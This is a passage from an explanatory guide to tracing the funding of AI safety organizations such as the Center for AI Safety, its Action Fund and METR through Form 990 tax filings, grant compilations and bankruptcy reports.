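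That description was not drafted very carefully. The "OpenAI Scholars" program in the 2023 return became "OpenAI Foundation Scholars" in 2024, and the nonprofit became the governing body "for all of OpenAI Foundation", which is its own name. Someone seems to have replaced "OpenAI" with the new name throughout. It would be risky to assume that the nonprofit chose every word of the mission statement in the same document carefully.

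But the audit committee approved the return, and every director received a copy before OpenAI filed it. Although the return covers 2024, Altman signed it three weeks after the restructuring, so the new mission is better evidence of how OpenAI described itself in November 2025 than of anything it decided in 2024.

The other deletion is more informative because it accompanied a change in legal structure. OpenAI had described itself as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" in 2020 and again in 2023, when its investors' profits were capped. It dropped those words just after giving investors ordinary shares with no cap. The change in legal structure is much stronger evidence than the change in wording. Neither deletion shows whether OpenAI did less safety work. Showing that would require evidence about its staff, spending and decisions, and Form 990 doesn't cover most of these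 because they belong to the company.

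## Tracing who funds whom: the Center for AI Safety and others

OpenAI's returns list the charities it gives money to but not its own donors. The same is true of almost every public charity, so anyone tracing who funds the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) has to look in other organizations' returns. This is hard for CAIS because it is young and some of its largest reported donors never filed a return. CAIS had revenue of about $6.7 million in 2022, its first year, then $16.1 million in 2023 and $10.2 million in 2024.

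### Why donors' names are missing

Charities report their large donors to the IRS on Schedule B, which generally covers anyone who gave at least $5,000 in the year. Many publicly supported charities can use a higher threshold of 2% of the year's contributions. But federal law lets a public charity remove donors' names and addresses from the copy that the public sees. Since 2020, 501(c)(4) organizations haven't had to give the IRS their donors' names, although they must keep them in their own records.

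Private foundations have no such protection, so their donors' names are public. On Form 990-PF, a foundation also lists any managers who have supplied more than 2% of its contributions. Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 names Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Readers can therefore follow money from the couple to the foundation and on to the groups it supports.

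### Searching the givers' returns

Charities use Schedule I to list grants of more than $5,000 to organizations in the United States, with each recipient's EIN. The grant list in Form 990-PF has no minimum amount, but also no column for EINs. To find grants to CAIS, a reader can run the full-text search on "Center for AI Safety" and on "Center for Artificial Intelligence Safety", another name it has used. Searching for its EIN without the hyphen, 881751310, may also find grants where the giver typed the name differently.

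Without an EIN, readers have to identify the recipient from other details. Good Ventures Foundation's list gives CAIS's address in San Francisco and the code "PC", for public charity. CAIS's lobbying affiliate uses the same address, but it isn't a public charity, and it didn't exist until July 2023, just after the foundation's fiscal year ended.

The stated purpose of a grant is often less helpful. In the same year, the foundation paid $26.7 million to the RAND Corporation, a large policy research organization, in four grants all labeled "general support". RAND works on many subjects, so a reader can't tell from the list how much of that money was for AI.

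### Checking $13 million in grants

Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a page that compiles grants from funders' tax returns, lists 12 grants to CAIS in 2023 and 2024. They total $12,992,671, or 49% of CAIS's revenue for those years.

| Giver | Amount | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures Foundation | $9,185,729 | Confirmed in the foundation's Form 990-PF |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $2,505,740 | Grantable only |
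| Georgetown University | $360,869 | Grantable only; labeled "Subaward" |
| OpenAI's nonprofit | $333,333 | Grantable; fits the total in OpenAI's return |
| Vanguard Charitable | $216,000 | Grantable only |
| Four smaller givers | $391,000 | Grantable only |

The largest figure is the easiest to confirm. Good Ventures Foundation lists two grants to the Center for AI Safety, of $5,160,000 and $4,025,729, which match Grantable's figures to the dollar. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended both. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* dates the first to November 2022, and Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* dates the second to April 2023. Good Ventures paid both grants, so a reader who searched only for a tax return from Open Philanthropy would miss $9.2 million.

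OpenAI's grant total for 2024 allows a quick check without the full list of grants. OpenAI reported $7,610,333, and subtracting the $333,333 for CAIS leaves exactly $7,277,000, so a $333,333 grant would explain why the total ends in 333. This is only circumstantial evidence, and the entry in Schedule I would settle the question. Since $333,333 is a third of $1 million, it may be one installment of a larger grant.

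One funder's records can show grants to many recipients. AllMind's *OpenAI Nonprofit Gave $7.5 Million in 2024 Before Restructuring*, a summary of a news report, describes grants to more than a dozen universities, with most of the money going to AI safety research. The largest grant was $1 million to the AI Safety Fund at the Meridian Institute, which later announced that it was disbanding. The summary's total is about $110,000 less than the total in OpenAI's tax return. Grants to foreign universities could explain the difference, because filers report them on Schedule F instead of Schedule I.

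The $2.5 million figure for Silicon Valley Community Foundation needs more care, because Grantable is the only source for it and several charities file under similar names. A 2023 *Schedule I (Form 990)* attributed to the community foundation belongs to the Skoll Fund, which uses the foundation's name in its address but has its own EIN, 77-0528216. To check the figure, a reader would need the community foundation's own return.

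### The untraced half

The 49% may be too high. Good Ventures Foundation's fiscal year runs from July to June, while CAIS uses the calendar year. Grantable dates both of the foundation's grants to 2023, the year in which that fiscal year ended. If CAIS keeps accrual accounts, as MIRI does, it would normally have counted the $5.16 million grant when the donor committed to it, probably in November 2022. Moving that grant to 2022 reduces the traced share of 2023 and 2024 revenue to 30%.

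Other grants would raise the share. In October 2023, Open Philanthropy recommended an "exit grant" of $1,866,559, enough to run CAIS for about a year. If Good Ventures Foundation paid it by June 2024, it should be in the next Form 990-PF. ProPublica's page *Good Ventures Foundation* includes that year, but Grantable's list of the foundation's grants to CAIS stops in 2023. Cause IQ, another company that compiles tax returns, lists another $909,000 on its page *Center for AI Safety*, from Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs donate money.

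If both grants belong to 2023 or 2024, the traced share is about 60% with the $5.16 million and 40% without it. This range could still be too high, because the exit grant may have reached CAIS through one of the givers already in the table and so been counted twice.

Some of the traced money also has no known original donor. It came from charities that run accounts called donor-advised funds. A donor takes a tax deduction on paying into an account and later recommends grants from it, but the charity, called the sponsor, legally owns the money and appears as the giver. Three sponsors, Silicon Valley Community Foundation, Vanguard Charitable and Daffy, together gave CAIS $2.8 million, over a fifth of Grantable's total. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* names another large sponsor, National Philanthropic Trust, among CAIS's major funders, though Grantable doesn't list it.

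Nonprofit Explorer identifies the sponsors of donor-advised funds but not the donors behind the accounts. For example, ProPublica's page *Dechomai Foundation Inc* has the note "Operated a donor-advised fund" and a reference to Schedule D, which gives the number of accounts and the totals paid in and out but not donors' names.

Georgetown's "subaward" raises a similar problem, since a subaward passes on part of a grant from another funder. Georgetown received at least $19.3 million from Good Ventures Foundation in the year to June 2023, but it has many other funders, and these records don't connect that money to CAIS. The rest of CAIS's revenue probably came largely from individuals and companies, which don't file Form 990, or from grants that the compilations missed.

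### FTX and the accounts for 2022

FTX's payments to CAIS became public through a bankruptcy investigation. After the cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022, its new management began looking for money that had left the company. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023), FTX told the court that it had transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS in 2022 and asked for a subpoena to find out more.

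PYMNTS's *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried’s Payment to AI Nonprofit* (2023) reports that the transfers took place between May and September. It also quotes FTX as saying that CAIS had "rejected" requests to account for the money voluntarily. This is FTX's side of the dispute, given while it was seeking a court order.

FTX's $6.5 million is hard to reconcile with CAIS's return, which reported $6,658,500 in contributions for 2022. The FTX money would make up 98% of that total, but two grants that Open Philanthropy recommended, together worth $6,593,000, would make up 99%. One is the $5.16 million from November 2022, and the other is $1,433,000 for a philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes at a 2022 conference.

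CAIS can't have counted all of this money as contributions in 2022. Its balance sheet suggests that it probably didn't record the FTX money as a debt it might have to repay, either. CAIS started in 2022, and its revenue that year exceeded its expenses by $5,843,300. Its total assets at the end of the year were $5,943,414, so it could have had only about $100,000 in debts.

Perhaps FTX paid another organization that was holding money for CAIS, or CAIS counted the Good Ventures grant in 2023. If the second explanation is correct, Grantable put the $5.16 million in the right year. CAIS's unredacted Schedule B would probably settle this, but the public can't see it.

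### One name, several filers

CAIS has a separate lobbying organization, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a 501(c)(4) that files its own returns under EIN 93-2442608. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* lists its 2023 revenue as $718,870 and its expenses as $139,139. The fund registered to lobby the federal government in September 2023, two months after it was founded. Its website lists priorities such as chip manufacturing in the United States and the security of computing hardware.

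The two organizations share an address and a president, Dan Hendrycks, and CAIS's chief operating officer is the Action Fund's secretary. CAIS's return alone would therefore understate what the two together spend on influencing policy. Adding the two returns together could count the same money twice, so it helps to check Schedules I and R first for transfers between the organizations.

Gifts to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and the CAIS Action Fund are easy to confuse. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety, Action Fund* records $1 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, in 2024. The wiki's entry lists the Action Fund as the recipient, but the source data it quotes lists CAIS. An automated check still marked the record as "confirmed" because it compared only the recipient's general name and the amount. The difference matters because a charity can spend only a limited part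 of its budget on lobbying. If the Action Fund's total contributions for 2024 were below $1 million, it was probably not the recipient.

The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organization, also has a separate US entity, whose return doesn't cover the British one. More than one organization has filed under the name Good Ventures, too. ProPublica's *Good Ventures* page covers one that is separate from the foundation that funded CAIS. That organization is no longer on the IRS's list of exempt organizations, and its last return on the site is for a period ending in October 2018. According to Good Ventures' *Governance* page, the foundation is also associated with "other entities that make grants and investments", so its Form 990-PF may not cover all the giving done under the Good Ventures name.

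Similar names can also belong to unrelated groups. In the year to June 2023, Good Ventures Foundation gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group often called ARC. It also gave $3 million to "ARC Research Institute", which does biomedical research. Someone who searched for "ARC" and counted both grants as AI safety funding would get a total more than three times the correct amount.

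### METR: a record that starts in 2024

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* has data only for 2024, when METR received $13.6 million and spent $8.2 million. Its net income and year-end net assets were both $5,404,631, so it must have started the year with zero net assets.

METR's work began earlier, as a team within the Alignment Research Center. Six of the eleven paid people in METR's pay table received a total of $457,601 from related organizations, most likely because the Alignment Research Center paid them for the first part of the year. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, received $172,737 from METR and $75,637 from related organizations. The first figure alone understates her 2024 pay by about 30%.

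The same caution applies to METR's income, because some of the contributions that made up 99.7% of its revenue could be money that donors had first given to the Alignment Research Center for METR's work. Schedule I of the center's return should show any such transfer. The center's earlier returns also cover METR's history, although they combine METR's costs with those of other research.

### Organizations that file no Form 990

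Many organizations that fund or carry out AI safety work have no page of their own on Nonprofit Explorer, but most of them appear in another record.

| Type | Example | Record to use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Company announcements, news reports and court papers |
| Foreign charity | AI Safety Support, in Australia | The charity or company register of its own country |
| University center | Center for Human-Compatible AI, at Berkeley | The center's or university's reports, and givers' returns |
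| Limited liability company that gives money | Chan Zuckerberg Initiative | The giver's own grants database |
| Project under a fiscal sponsor | Epoch, in 2022–23 | The sponsor's return, and givers' returns |

Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) that campaigns for AI regulation, and announced the gift on its website in February 2026. By June 2026 the group said it had raised $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026), and a person familiar with the matter said Anthropic hadn't given any more. The group's tax return will show how much it raised but not from whom. The group has ties to three political action committees, which must name their donors to the Federal Election Commission. But if Public First Action gives money to one of them, the committee's report will generally name Public First Action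 as the donor, not Anthropic.

Foreign grant recipients are easier to identify in a foundation's tax return than in a public charity's. Good Ventures Foundation lists three grants to AI Safety Support, totaling $1.3 million. A US public charity would report the same grants on Schedule F, which normally gives the recipient's region but not its name.

University centers usually appear under the university's legal name, so searching by the grant's purpose works better. Good Ventures Foundation's return lists $2,382,185 for the Global Priorities Institute under "Chancellor Masters and Scholars of the University of Oxford". It lists another $2,506,291 for the institute under Effective Ventures Foundation, a British charity, so a search for grants to Oxford would find less than half the total.

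Searching by purpose also finds grants for projects under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that receives and spends money for a project that lacks its own tax-exempt status. For example, Good Ventures Foundation paid the research group Rethink Priorities $1.96 million for "Epoch's work on AI-related topics". Epoch, which studies trends in AI, was a project of Rethink Priorities at the time, so Rethink Priorities' revenue would include that money.

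In the same year, the foundation also paid Rethink Priorities $690,000 for "project consulting". Because this was a payment for services rather than a grant, it appears in a separate table of contractors, and a search of the grant list alone would miss it.
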